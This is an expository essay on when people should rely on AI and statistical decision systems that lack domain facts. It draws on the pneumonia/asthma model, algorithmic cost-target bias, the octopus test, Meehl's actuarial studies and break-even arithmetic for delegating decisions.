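# When to rely on AI systems that lack awareness of the domain

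## What a system can be unaware of, and what it means to rely on it

People take advice from computer systems, or let them make decisions, in medicine, lending, hiring and many other fields. The information these systems work from often leaves out something that matters to the decision, such as a fact about a patient or the reason somebody asked. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine study when a person should follow such a system anyway.

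*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions trained models to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One of the systems on trial produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believe the opposite, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

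Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 of these patients, and it learned the same thing. The model's inputs were 46 facts about each patient from medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but none recorded the intensive treatment that followed. A hospital that acted on the model's low scores would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had made them look safe.

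No hospital did. The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team never used them on patients because it assumed that they had learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody could see. In the newer model, whose terms a person can inspect one by one, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason, which gave some support to the team's worry. Measuring accuracy on test records did not reveal the problem and could hardly have done so, since the asthmatic patients in those records had received the same intensive care.

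### Four gaps in domain awareness

The domain of a decision is its field and setting, including the facts, conditions and purposes that bear on it. A system has domain awareness when it has access to the facts that matter there and its outputs respond to them correctly. This does not imply consciousness. The pneumonia model lacked domain awareness even though it had asthma among its inputs, because it moved the risk in the wrong direction for an admission decision. Four gaps can cause such failures, and more training data closes only some of them.

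Missing case facts are details of the particular case that the system never received. A resident writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient who brought in a chatbot's dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The chatbot had none of the clinical context a doctor needs to interpret such a result. Training data cannot supply these facts, because the data concern other people. The facts have to come with the case, through a form, a record the system can open, or a question to the user.

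Changed conditions, technically called distribution shift, are differences between the cases a system's makers built or tested it on and the cases it now handles. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err in a snowy landscape, so experienced photographers often override it there. If a system learns from examples, more data can close this gap, but only if they come from the new conditions; more photographs of gardens would do little to improve its performance in snow. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that retraining a neural network is too slow to help when the situation changes during use.

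A system has the wrong target when it predicts a quantity other than the one the decision depends on. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found that it predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less was spent on their care, and at any given score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Remedying the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, as its designers intended, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*. More cost data would therefore have improved only the cost predictions, and the algorithm needed a different target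 to fix the problem.

The pneumonia model also had the wrong target. It predicted patients' risk of death with the usual care, but the admission decision depended on their risk without it. Direct evidence of that risk for asthmatics would have to come from those whom hospitals sent home with pneumonia, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change people's treatment to collect cleaner data. They propose that an expert use existing medical knowledge to correct the model, either by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

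A purpose is unstated when nobody has told the system what the decision is for. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) pointed out that the asthma pattern would help an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will actually survive and how much to set aside for them. The same prediction is dangerous for a hospital deciding whom to admit. The patient records don't show whether the prediction is for an insurer or a hospital.

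*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible example from everyday use. A 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reported that he reached an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Bromide can replace chloride in uses such as cleaning, so ChatGPT may have given an answer that suited a purpose the man did not have. But the doctors could not verify the exchange, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. If the man did mention his diet, then he had stated his purpose and the chatbot failed in some other way.

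More training data can make a system better at guessing what people usually want, or at asking, but it cannot reveal what a particular person has left unsaid. A guess based on the usual purpose will still be wrong for someone whose purpose is unusual.

### Why wide knowledge leaves two of the gaps open

A general language model of 2026 may have learned a great deal of medicine or law in training, but it gets the facts of a case from the user's message, the attached files, and any connected records or tools. A model with thorough knowledge of contract law can therefore have no way to detect that the two parties agreed on a change by telephone last week, which is a missing case fact. More legal knowledge also would not reveal that the client would rather keep the customer than win the claim, which is an unstated purpose unless somebody mentions it.

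Access to records helps, and so does a model that asks questions before it answers, but both depend on somebody having written the fact down or recognising that it matters. The column in Communications of the ACM rightly observes that some things are so obvious to people that they never state them. Its conclusion that machines cannot read context is too strong for current general models, which infer a good deal of what a user leaves out.

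General models also make the gap harder to notice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the models' versatility can foster an "illusion of universal competence". A doctor using a pneumonia calculator with 46 input fields can see that none of them is for treatment. A chat window has no such list, and an answer can read just as fluently when nobody entered the deciding fact.

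### Advice and delegation

How much a gap matters depends on whether a person judges each output before it takes effect. Someone does when the system only gives advice, but not when the decision is delegated to it. Suppose the pneumonia model gives a low score to a patient with asthma. If the score is advice, the doctor at the bedside can use knowledge the model lacks and admit the patient. If the hospital lets the score route patients automatically, someone must have foreseen the problem and written an exception, because delegating means judging a whole class of cases in advance.

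Most experimental work concerns advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that every definition of appropriate reliance in them assumes a person who keeps control of the final decision. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls this person the human-in-the-loop, meaning someone who can override the system's recommendation. A clerk who has this power but approves every recommendation unread is nominally taking advice while in practice delegating the decisions to the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without weighing other available evidence, makes this more likely.

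### Reliance and how researchers measure it

Reliance is something a person does, while trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) notes that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best choice available. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for a decision with two options.

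| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct adherence: the decision is right | Wrong overriding: the decision is wrong |
| **System wrong** | Wrong adherence: the decision is wrong | Correct overriding: the decision is right |

How often a person follows a system is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Suppose a system is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7 of the 10. If the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the person instead overrides three right recommendations and follows all three wrong ones, only four decisions are right.

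Many researchers use this table to define over-reliance as wrong adherence and under-reliance as wrong overriding. Raees and Papangelis's review calls this the traditional view, and 10 of the 22 studies it covers use it. This view ignores what the person would have done alone. More exactly, over-reliance is following a system when one's own judgment would have done better, and under-reliance is rejecting a system when it would have done better. A doctor who follows a system that misses a tumour makes a wrong decision, but this is not over-reliance if the doctor would have missed the tumour anyway.

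To capture this, Schemmer and colleagues have participants decide, see the advice, and decide again. Two measures follow:

- Relative AI reliance: among the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: among the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

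Cases where the person and the system agree from the start are excluded because nobody can infer reliance from them, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. Another 10 studies in the review take this approach. The remaining two examine whether the system's influence on the person helped or harmed. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the two-step procedure differs from settings outside the laboratory, where people often see the recommendation before they have formed a view, and that a first guess can anchor the second.

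### Why correctness cannot be the rule

Both sets of measures depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Researchers who have the answers can use them, but they fail as guidance because a person who already knew whether the recommendation was right would not need it. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and add a second objection. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, and the system predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, it was appropriate to follow the system for the first applicant and inappropriate for the second, though nobody could have told them apart.

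Outcome grading can also give high scores to people who are often wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers and a system that is right 10 per cent of the time, with explanations that always let users tell when it is right. Avery, who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent with the system. Blake, who is right 50 per cent of the time alone, reaches 55 per cent. Both score as near-perfect because they follow the system exactly when it is right, even though Blake is still wrong 45 per cent of the time.

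Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance: follow the system where one can expect it to do better than oneself. Appropriate reliance in this sense means following a system in the cases where this gives the better expected result, judged by what a person could know at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put it in mathematical form. They define the reliance level as

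γ = Pr(final choice = system's recommendation | system and person disagree)

and compare it with the γ of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same case and the same two recommendations and picks between them so as to maximise the expected payoff. A person with a higher γ than the ideal over-relies, and one with a lower γ under-relies.

The definition lets them split a person's losses. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff, B the person's, and Rᵐ the best payoff open to someone who follows the system exactly as often as the person does but chooses the occasions perfectly. Then

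R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B).

The term R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the model too often or too rarely, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. A doctor might override the pneumonia model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but override it for the wrong patients and follow it for those with asthma. All of the doctor's loss would then be in Rᵐ − B, and advice to trust the model more or less would not address the error.

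The split also explains an apparent contradiction in the experiments. People with the system's advice often do better than people alone and worse than the system alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But researchers who score the same experiments by correctness find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which they call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the usual definition of reliance, which does not separate what a person believes about the system's accuracy from how the person uses the evidence in a given case.

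The simplest basis for an expectation about a system is its past record. But the record alone supports only a policy of always or never following the system, which cannot do better than the better of the person and the system. To improve on that, the person needs some feature of the case that correlates with the system's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern anyone could spot, from systematic errors, which a person may learn to recognise. A gap in domain awareness often produces systematic errors, and sometimes the feature that goes with them is easy to see, like snow in the viewfinder or asthma in the patient's history.

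A doctor who knows why the asthmatic patients in the records survived relies on the model inappropriately if she sends an asthmatic patient home because of a low score. If the patient happens to recover, the table still counts a correct adherence. If she sends home a low-scoring patient with no history of asthma and that patient dies, the table counts a wrong adherence, but her reliance was appropriate if she had good reason to expect the model to judge such patients better than she could.

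## Whether a system must understand a domain to be relied on in it

A doctor who knows how hospitals treat patients with asthma can expect the pneumonia model to make mistakes on them. Some writers think that giving the model such facts would not solve the main problem. They argue that a computer does not understand what its words and numbers stand for, so people should not depend on it for decisions that require understanding. Others argue that people have always depended on things that understand nothing, such as medicines, and that good test results are reason enough to rely on a system.

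### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural-language understanding, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It cannot visit or see the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A's messages. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place.

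The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, so it sends the kind of praise that B used to send, and A may well take this for a real answer. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

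Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchange messages. It receives every e but never an i, so it cannot learn how the two are related, however long it listens. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text is in the same position.

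The bear illustrates a further claim, that a system without meaning will eventually reveal that lack in what it writes. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly find new things to talk about, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. The argument's practical force depends on the assumption that memorising is the only substitute for understanding. It would not apply to a system that could work out new replies from the patterns in old messages.

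Bender's talk slides, *ChatGP-why* (2023), present a version of the thought experiment without an emergency. Someone has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand but nobody to talk to, and the librarians have removed every document that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. Bender holds that this person could learn Thai only by using outside information, for instance by recognising the translation of a book they know well.

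### Replies about meaning

One reply is that text contains more information about the world than these stories suggest. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some authors answer the octopus story this way, and cites Søgaard. A language model stores each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words that people use in similar contexts lie close together. Søgaard argues that because people write about a world they share, the layout of the words comes to resemble the layout of the things they refer to.

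In one thought experiment, a radio picks up only talk programmes. From these it learns that people use "violet" and "purple" in nearly the same way, and "yellow" and "turquoise" less similarly, which gives it a map of colour words. An engineer has also given it a one-pixel camera, which supplies a second map, of colours as the camera measures them. If the two maps have the same shape and that shape is not symmetrical, they fit together in only one way, so the radio could match words to colours without anyone telling it which was which.

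Søgaard also tried this with real systems, using a few pairs of pictures and words to fit a linear map between an image model's points and a language model's. When he tested the map on other pairs, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates in 68 per cent of cases, and larger language models did better. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that a simple linear map can closely align text and image models.

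These results bear on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. A system learns from English text and many photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit the test is unfair, and say the unfairness shows what is missing from the training data. The alignment results suggest that less is missing than they thought. But Søgaard's map needed some matched pairs to start from, and placing a picture within 100 words of the right one falls far short of counting the jumping dogs in it.

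In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to an astronomer. Early astronomers could only watch lights move across the sky and did not know the mechanism, but they still arrived at good theories, partly by preferring simple ones. The octopus could do the same by considering every theory of the world above the sea that would explain the messages and choosing the simplest. Guerzhoy grants that being unable to run experiments while it only listens may slow the octopus down, but points out that Kepler worked largely from data Tycho Brahe had already collected. He concludes that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus must fail.

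A wrong theory can fit the observations very well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre made their predictions fit by adding epicycles, which are circles upon circles, and Copernicus's first models predicted no better than the best of theirs. An epicycle model is good enough for predicting where Mars will appear next month, but useless for aiming a spacecraft at it.

Whether any of this counts as meaning depends partly on the definition. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. The octopus lacks meaning if meaning requires reference, but a language model's representations can arguably carry some meaning if sense counts too. The linguist Christopher Manning, interviewed in *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), goes further and treats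 a word's meaning as a description of the contexts in which it appears. The choice of definition would not change how useful a reply about bears is to A.

### Whether the advice is any good

Bender and Koller gave their bear-attack example to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" When they wrote the prompt so that a survival expert would answer, one completion recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also asked the model to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten and five, as well as one continuation with no number. They argued that no model trained purely on text could do this sum.

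That prediction failed within months. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from GPT-3, the next model in the series, and, after some coaxing, reasonable-sounding advice about bears. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) observes that the language models of its day often gave plausible replies to such requests. Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, credits AI with gold medals in mathematics competitions, though she thinks it still lacks a model of the world. Current general models answer questions like A's fluently and usually sensibly.

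People discussing the paper online attribute this to the enormous amount that has been written about bears, sticks and rope. The text records how heavy sticks are, what rope can hold together and how much force would hurt a bear. A system that has learned these relations can combine them into advice that works, even if it could not recognise a bear by sight. This argument holds only if the text contains the relevant relations and the system combines them correctly in a situation nobody has described. The first condition is very likely to be met for bears, but much less likely for the layout of a particular factory.

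The octopus had seen only two people's messages, which presumably seldom mentioned bears. It may therefore have failed because it did not grasp what the words meant, or because it had read too little about bears. An English speaker who grew up on an island without bears and had never read about them might do no better, but nobody would conclude that this person did not understand English.

A also doesn't say which kind of bear is chasing her, and any adviser would need to know. The usual advice in North America is to fight back against a black bear but to play dead when a brown bear attacks. B understands every word of her message and would still have to ask, because B couldn't learn the answer from a richer theory of meaning or from more reading about bears.

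Michael defends the octopus test against those who score it by GPT-3's answers. He says that it illustrates a difference between two processes and was never meant as a diagnostic test. The bear example stands for B's ability to cope with new concepts, anticipate what A needs and invent a solution, and repeating a park service's advice shows little of this ability. But he also points out that the claim is weak when read this way, because it means only that a system trained on text alone would fail some test. Every human adviser would fail some test too, so A cannot use the claim to decide whether to take the advice she is given.

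The argument may not apply to the systems people now use, because many current general models learn from images as well as text. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training included something beyond text, such as photographs, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) stresses that their argument supports no strong prediction about such models.

The catapult is the more useful part of the story for deciding whether to rely on a system. A accepts "Cool idea, great job!" as a considered response because she supplies the meaning herself. Readers do the same with any fluent text, so the fact that an answer makes sense to them is poor evidence that it will work.

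### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a broader argument that does not depend on language. He distinguished reckoning, the calculative rationality at which computers excel, from judgment, which is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and must also suit the situation and be accountable to it. He expected AI to produce reckoning systems that would change the world, but saw nothing in the field that approached judgment.

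Mitchell, who knew Smith for over 30 years, writes that this remains true. She quotes his fears that people will rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment, and that they will be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect only that from human thought. By her account, Smith held that a judge must be able to tell appearance from reality and care about the difference, and that current computer systems cannot judge because nothing matters to them.

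Mitchell connects this to reliance through a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms, he comes to a door marked "Everything Else", which opens onto the world outside. Mitchell argues that however much a system trains on, some situations will remain outside its training, and AI cannot yet deal with them reliably. People can work out what to do in new situations because they are engaged with the world and have concepts for it.

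The argument holds only if success in new situations depends on caring about the world, which is doubtful. A frightened parent cares more about a child's fever than the doctor does but may judge it less accurately. A chess program has nothing at stake, yet it plays well in positions no one has reached before. This shows that a system can succeed in new cases without caring about them, but chess has fixed rules and a hospital ward does not, so it doesn't show that a system can handle everything behind Grover's door. Mitchell's observation that present systems are unreliable there is a separate, empirical claim, which a buyer can test for a given system and task.

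Someone who accepts Smith's distinction still has to decide when to use a system. Smith calls judgment the standard human thinking should aspire to, but people often fall short of it. A hospital choosing between a model and an overworked doctor needs to know how often each is wrong and how much harm each one's mistakes do. The doctor's capacity for judgment affects that comparison only when she uses it. If she uses it rarely or badly, patients may be better off with the model, even for a decision that seems to call for judgment.

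The distinction also does not sort tasks into those that need judgment and those that need only reckoning, because many decisions contain both technical questions, which could be left to machines, and political or moral ones, which call for judgment. Estimating a pneumonia patient's risk of death is a technical matter, but deciding how much risk justifies a hospital bed when beds are short is not. Mitchell ends by saying that the field is "in desperate need" of the map that Smith wanted, which would help people decide what kinds of task to assign to humans and to machines.

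The concern about accountability remains despite these objections. A system with nothing at stake cannot be held accountable for a decision, which is a reason to make a named person responsible for it. It does not follow that this person should decide without help.

### Relying on a tested record

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Experience and trials showed that both drugs helped. Plausible theories, however, have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that doctors should care more about whether careful testing has shown an AI system to be accurate at its task than about whether anyone can explain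 how it works.

He asked whether people must understand the system, while Smith and the octopus test concern whether the system understands anything. His argument applies to both questions, because aspirin relieves headaches without understanding them. Its main premise is that success in the tested cases will carry over to the next one. This is reasonable for a drug, since human bodies are much alike and their chemistry does not differ between hospitals. But a model's accuracy can also depend on how a hospital keeps its records and whom it sends to intensive care, and an administrator can change either in a month. The comparison with drugs is therefore weaker than it looks, although it does show that understanding is not always necessary.

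Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person who sees a tree in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if they know no optics. Durán and Jongsma apply this theory to computer systems and name four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable: technical verification and validation, checks that its results are robust, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A doctor with such evidence can be justified in believing an output even if they can't follow how the system reached it.

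They do not think this alone justifies acting on it. The doctor still has to deliberate about what would be desirable for the patient. For example, the pneumonia model's scores could be reliable predictions and still be dangerous to use in deciding whom to send home.

Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind any single output can be described in many ways, and how reliable it is can depend on the description. Suppose five of every 100 pneumonia patients have asthma, and a model is wrong about all five and right about the other 95. It is 95 per cent reliable as a process for assessing pneumonia patients, but always wrong as a process for assessing pneumonia patients with asthma. The record contains both figures, but to find the second, somebody has to know to look at asthma patients separately.

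### Cases unlike those in the record

Splitting up the record cannot help with a kind of case that is not in it. If a system makes no errors in 1,000 test cases, a standard calculation puts its true error rate below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds only if future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. Let e be the error rate on cases like those in the record, u the error rate on cases unlike them, and q the share of future cases that are unlike them. The overall error rate is then

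(1 − q)e + qu.

If e is 2 per cent and q is 5 per cent, the overall error rate is 1.9 per cent if the system gets every unfamiliar case right and 6.9 per cent if it gets every one wrong. Testing the system on another million ordinary cases would make the estimate of e more precise but would not narrow that range. When q is very small, u hardly affects the average, but it matters a great deal to the person whose case is exceptional. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who is forecast to go to the cinema but has a broken leg.

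Developers can learn something about u by testing a system on deliberately unusual cases, and some methods flag cases that differ from the tested ones. The other source of evidence is understanding why the system succeeds. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug from the body can predict that a patient with failing kidneys will need less of it, even if the trials excluded such patients. The prediction may be wrong, as London's history of mistaken theories suggests, but it is better than assuming the trial result applies to everyone.

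The two sides are closer in practice than in their arguments. Bender and Koller grant that models trained on text learn a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications". In her later slides Bender accepts machine-written text for some purposes, such as conversation practice for language learners, where only the form matters or where people can check the content thoroughly and efficiently. She also asks that developers test the software for its intended use and that a person or organisation be accountable for what it produces, and none of these conditions requires the system to understand anything.

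She rejects language models for looking up information, and says that a system that is right 95 per cent of the time is arguably more dangerous for this purpose than one that is right 70 per cent of the time. In 100 answers, the weaker system makes 30 errors and the better one makes five. If nobody checks the better system, users of the weaker one would have to catch more than 25 of its errors to be left with fewer. That could happen if the errors are easy to spot, but her argument then depends on how people check answers, and would apply equally to a system that understood the domain.

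Durán and Jongsma include expert knowledge among the signs of reliability, so their account still relies on the domain understanding of the people who build and assess the system. London asks for evidence that a system is accurate at a particular task, and that evidence does not justify using the system for a different task.

If a system has a good record, that can justify relying on it in cases like those tested, even if it doesn't understand the domain. Understanding matters mainly because it gives us reason to expect success in cases unlike those tested. When the system has no understanding, people can supply some of it, as Caruana's team did with the asthma pattern.

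## When a system with missing information still decides better than a person

Paul Meehl spent much of his career defending prediction by formula, but his example of the man with a broken leg is the best-known objection to it. A formula gives a high probability that the man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows about the leg will make a better forecast. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the past cases used to fit it may not have included one.

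*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) opens with a quotation from the surgeon Atul Gawande, who concludes that no formula can take into account the infinite range of exceptions, such as a broken leg that keeps someone home for the evening. He is right, but a hospital or a lender choosing between a formula and a person has to compare them over all its cases, and most cases contain no such exception.

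### Formulas against expert judgment

Psychologists call a prediction clinical when an expert weighs the information in their head, and statistical or actuarial when a fixed rule combines it. Meehl compared the two in a 1954 book. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one selects them. In all but one, the rule predicted about as well as the expert or better.

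The experts often had far more information than the formula used. In a study by Sarbin, a clerk forecast the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The university's counsellors had both numbers, an interviewer's notes, further tests of aptitude, interests and personality, and an eight-page form. They had also met each student. Their forecasts correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's. The differences were not significant, so the extra information gave the counsellors no measurable gain in accuracy.

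Burgess studied 1,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons. His formula counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner pointed to success or failure on parole, without weighting them. Two prison psychiatrists were right in 85 and 80 per cent of their predictions of success, against 76 per cent for the formula. For predictions of failure, they were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the formula. The psychiatrists could set doubtful cases aside, which the formula could not, and Meehl thought it safe to favour the formula.

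Later reviews also favoured statistical methods. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989) found that the statistical method equalled or beat the expert in virtually all of nearly 100 comparisons. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed only studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods 13 per cent more accurate in their most stringent sample. The advantage is therefore modest, and in many studies the two methods tied.

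One reason that experts with more facts don't decide better is that people are poor at combining facts, even when they notice the right ones. Pollock's notes include a study in which skilled judges read the first interviews of a set of cases and rated several specific factors in each. A crude index built from those ratings correlated with the outcomes at 0.62, and at 0.52 on 47 new cases. When the same judges predicted the outcomes directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and the judges did not agree with one another.

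Meehl acknowledged limits to this evidence. All but one of his studies predicted success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Little was known about how skilled some of the clinicians were, and some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people whose outcomes they then predicted. Only five studies scored clinicians individually, so a few clinicians might have consistently beaten the formulas without anyone noticing.

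The results are still relevant to the broken leg. A counsellor who interviews a student can learn facts that the equation leaves out, such as that the student's father is dying or that the student plans to leave. The scores already include any such cases among the students, and the counsellors still did not come out ahead. Either such cases were rare, or the counsellors missed them, or they gained less from the ones they caught than they lost by judging ordinary students less consistently.

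### The break-even share of exceptional cases

How rare exceptions must be is a matter of arithmetic. Call a case ordinary if it lies within what the system was built for, and exceptional if something the system does not know changes the right answer. Let q be the share of exceptional cases. The system is right with probability a in ordinary cases and b in exceptional ones, and the person with probabilities h₁ and h₂. Their overall accuracies are

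system: (1 − q)a + qb

person: (1 − q)h₁ + qh₂.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the system is ahead when

(1 − q)(a − h₁) > q(h₂ − b).

The left side is what full delegation gains in ordinary cases, and the right side is what it loses in exceptional ones. Solving for q gives the break-even share. Full delegation wins while

q < (a − h₁) / ((a − h₁) + (h₂ − b)).

The formula applies when the system is better in ordinary cases and the person is better in exceptional ones. If one of them is better in both, no calculation is needed.

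A system might be right in 90 per cent of ordinary cases but only 40 per cent of exceptional ones, while a person is right in 80 per cent of both. The two are equally accurate overall when exceptional cases make up 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent, of the total. Below that share, the system decides better overall, even though it gets most exceptional cases wrong.

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake in an exceptional case costs k times as much as one in an ordinary case, the loss term becomes k(h₂ − b). With k = 5 the break-even share falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or about 4.8 per cent. Near that point, the side with fewer errors can be the worse choice, as it is for 1,000 cases of which 50 are exceptional:

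| | System alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 950 ordinary cases | 95 | 190 |
| Errors in 50 exceptional cases | 30 | 10 |
| Total errors | 125 | 200 |
| Total cost when exceptional errors count five times | 245 | 240 |

People are most likely to get h₂ wrong. It covers all exceptional cases, including those in which the person never learns the deciding fact, so people who imagine only an observer who knows about the broken leg will set it too close to 1. Suppose a doctor is always right in exceptional cases when she notices the deciding fact, and otherwise does no better than the system, which is right 40 per cent of the time. If she notices the fact in two thirds of exceptional cases, h₂ is 0.8. If she notices it in only a quarter, h₂ is 0.55 and the break-even share doubles to 40 per cent, assuming all errors are equally serious.

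The share of exceptional cases can also differ between places and change over time, so a result from one hospital may not hold in another. An average also hides groups such as the pneumonia patients with asthma. Once somebody can identify such a group, a hospital can leave those patients to doctors instead of choosing one policy for everybody. Whether a doctor should also overrule the system case by case depends on how well she can recognise the exceptions.

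### The value of context

The break-even formula assumes a value for the person's advantage in exceptional cases. The economists Iakovlev and Liang ask how large an advantage to expect when people can explain their circumstances in conversation. They compare an algorithm that uses many fixed inputs with a human evaluator who learns fewer facts but can learn different ones about each person.

In the model, a patient is a list of n yes-or-no facts, and a function f turns the list into the quantity being estimated, such as the severity of a disease. Both the algorithm and the human get the standard facts, such as symptoms and test results. The other facts are nonstandard, such as religious practices, finances or data from a fitness tracker. The algorithm gets the same subset of these for every patient. The human gets fewer, but they can be sleep habits for one patient and money troubles for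 another. Each evaluator estimates the severity by averaging f over all the lists that fit the known facts.

Iakovlev and Liang assume the best possible conversation, in which the human learns exactly those facts that leave the patient best off, rather than modeling the conversation itself. The value of context is the patient's payoff after this conversation minus the payoff if the evaluator had seen only the standard facts. This value is large for some functions. Suppose a patient's severity is c when a certain nonstandard fact matches a standard one and −c when it does not. An evaluator who sees only the standard fact estimates 0, and learning the other one moves the estimate to c or −c. A broken leg changes an estimate in this way, as does a fast that changes what a patient's dizziness means.

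The patient does not know f, however, and two assumptions describe what he believes about it:

- **Exchangeability.** The patient has no idea what part any nonstandard fact plays. Swapping the labels of these facts, or swapping yes and no, would leave his beliefs unchanged.
- **Constant unpredictability.** A longer list of facts does not make severity any easier to predict overall. It only allows the relation between the facts and the severity to be more complicated. Iakovlev and Liang choose this because credit and healthcare algorithms take in millions of inputs and still leave a good deal of uncertainty.

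Under these assumptions, the expected value of context provably shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows. With more facts, there are more sets the patient could reveal, and so more chances that one of them helps him. But more facts also remain unknown, so each estimate is an average over more possible patients and stays closer to the general mean, which outweighs the extra chances.

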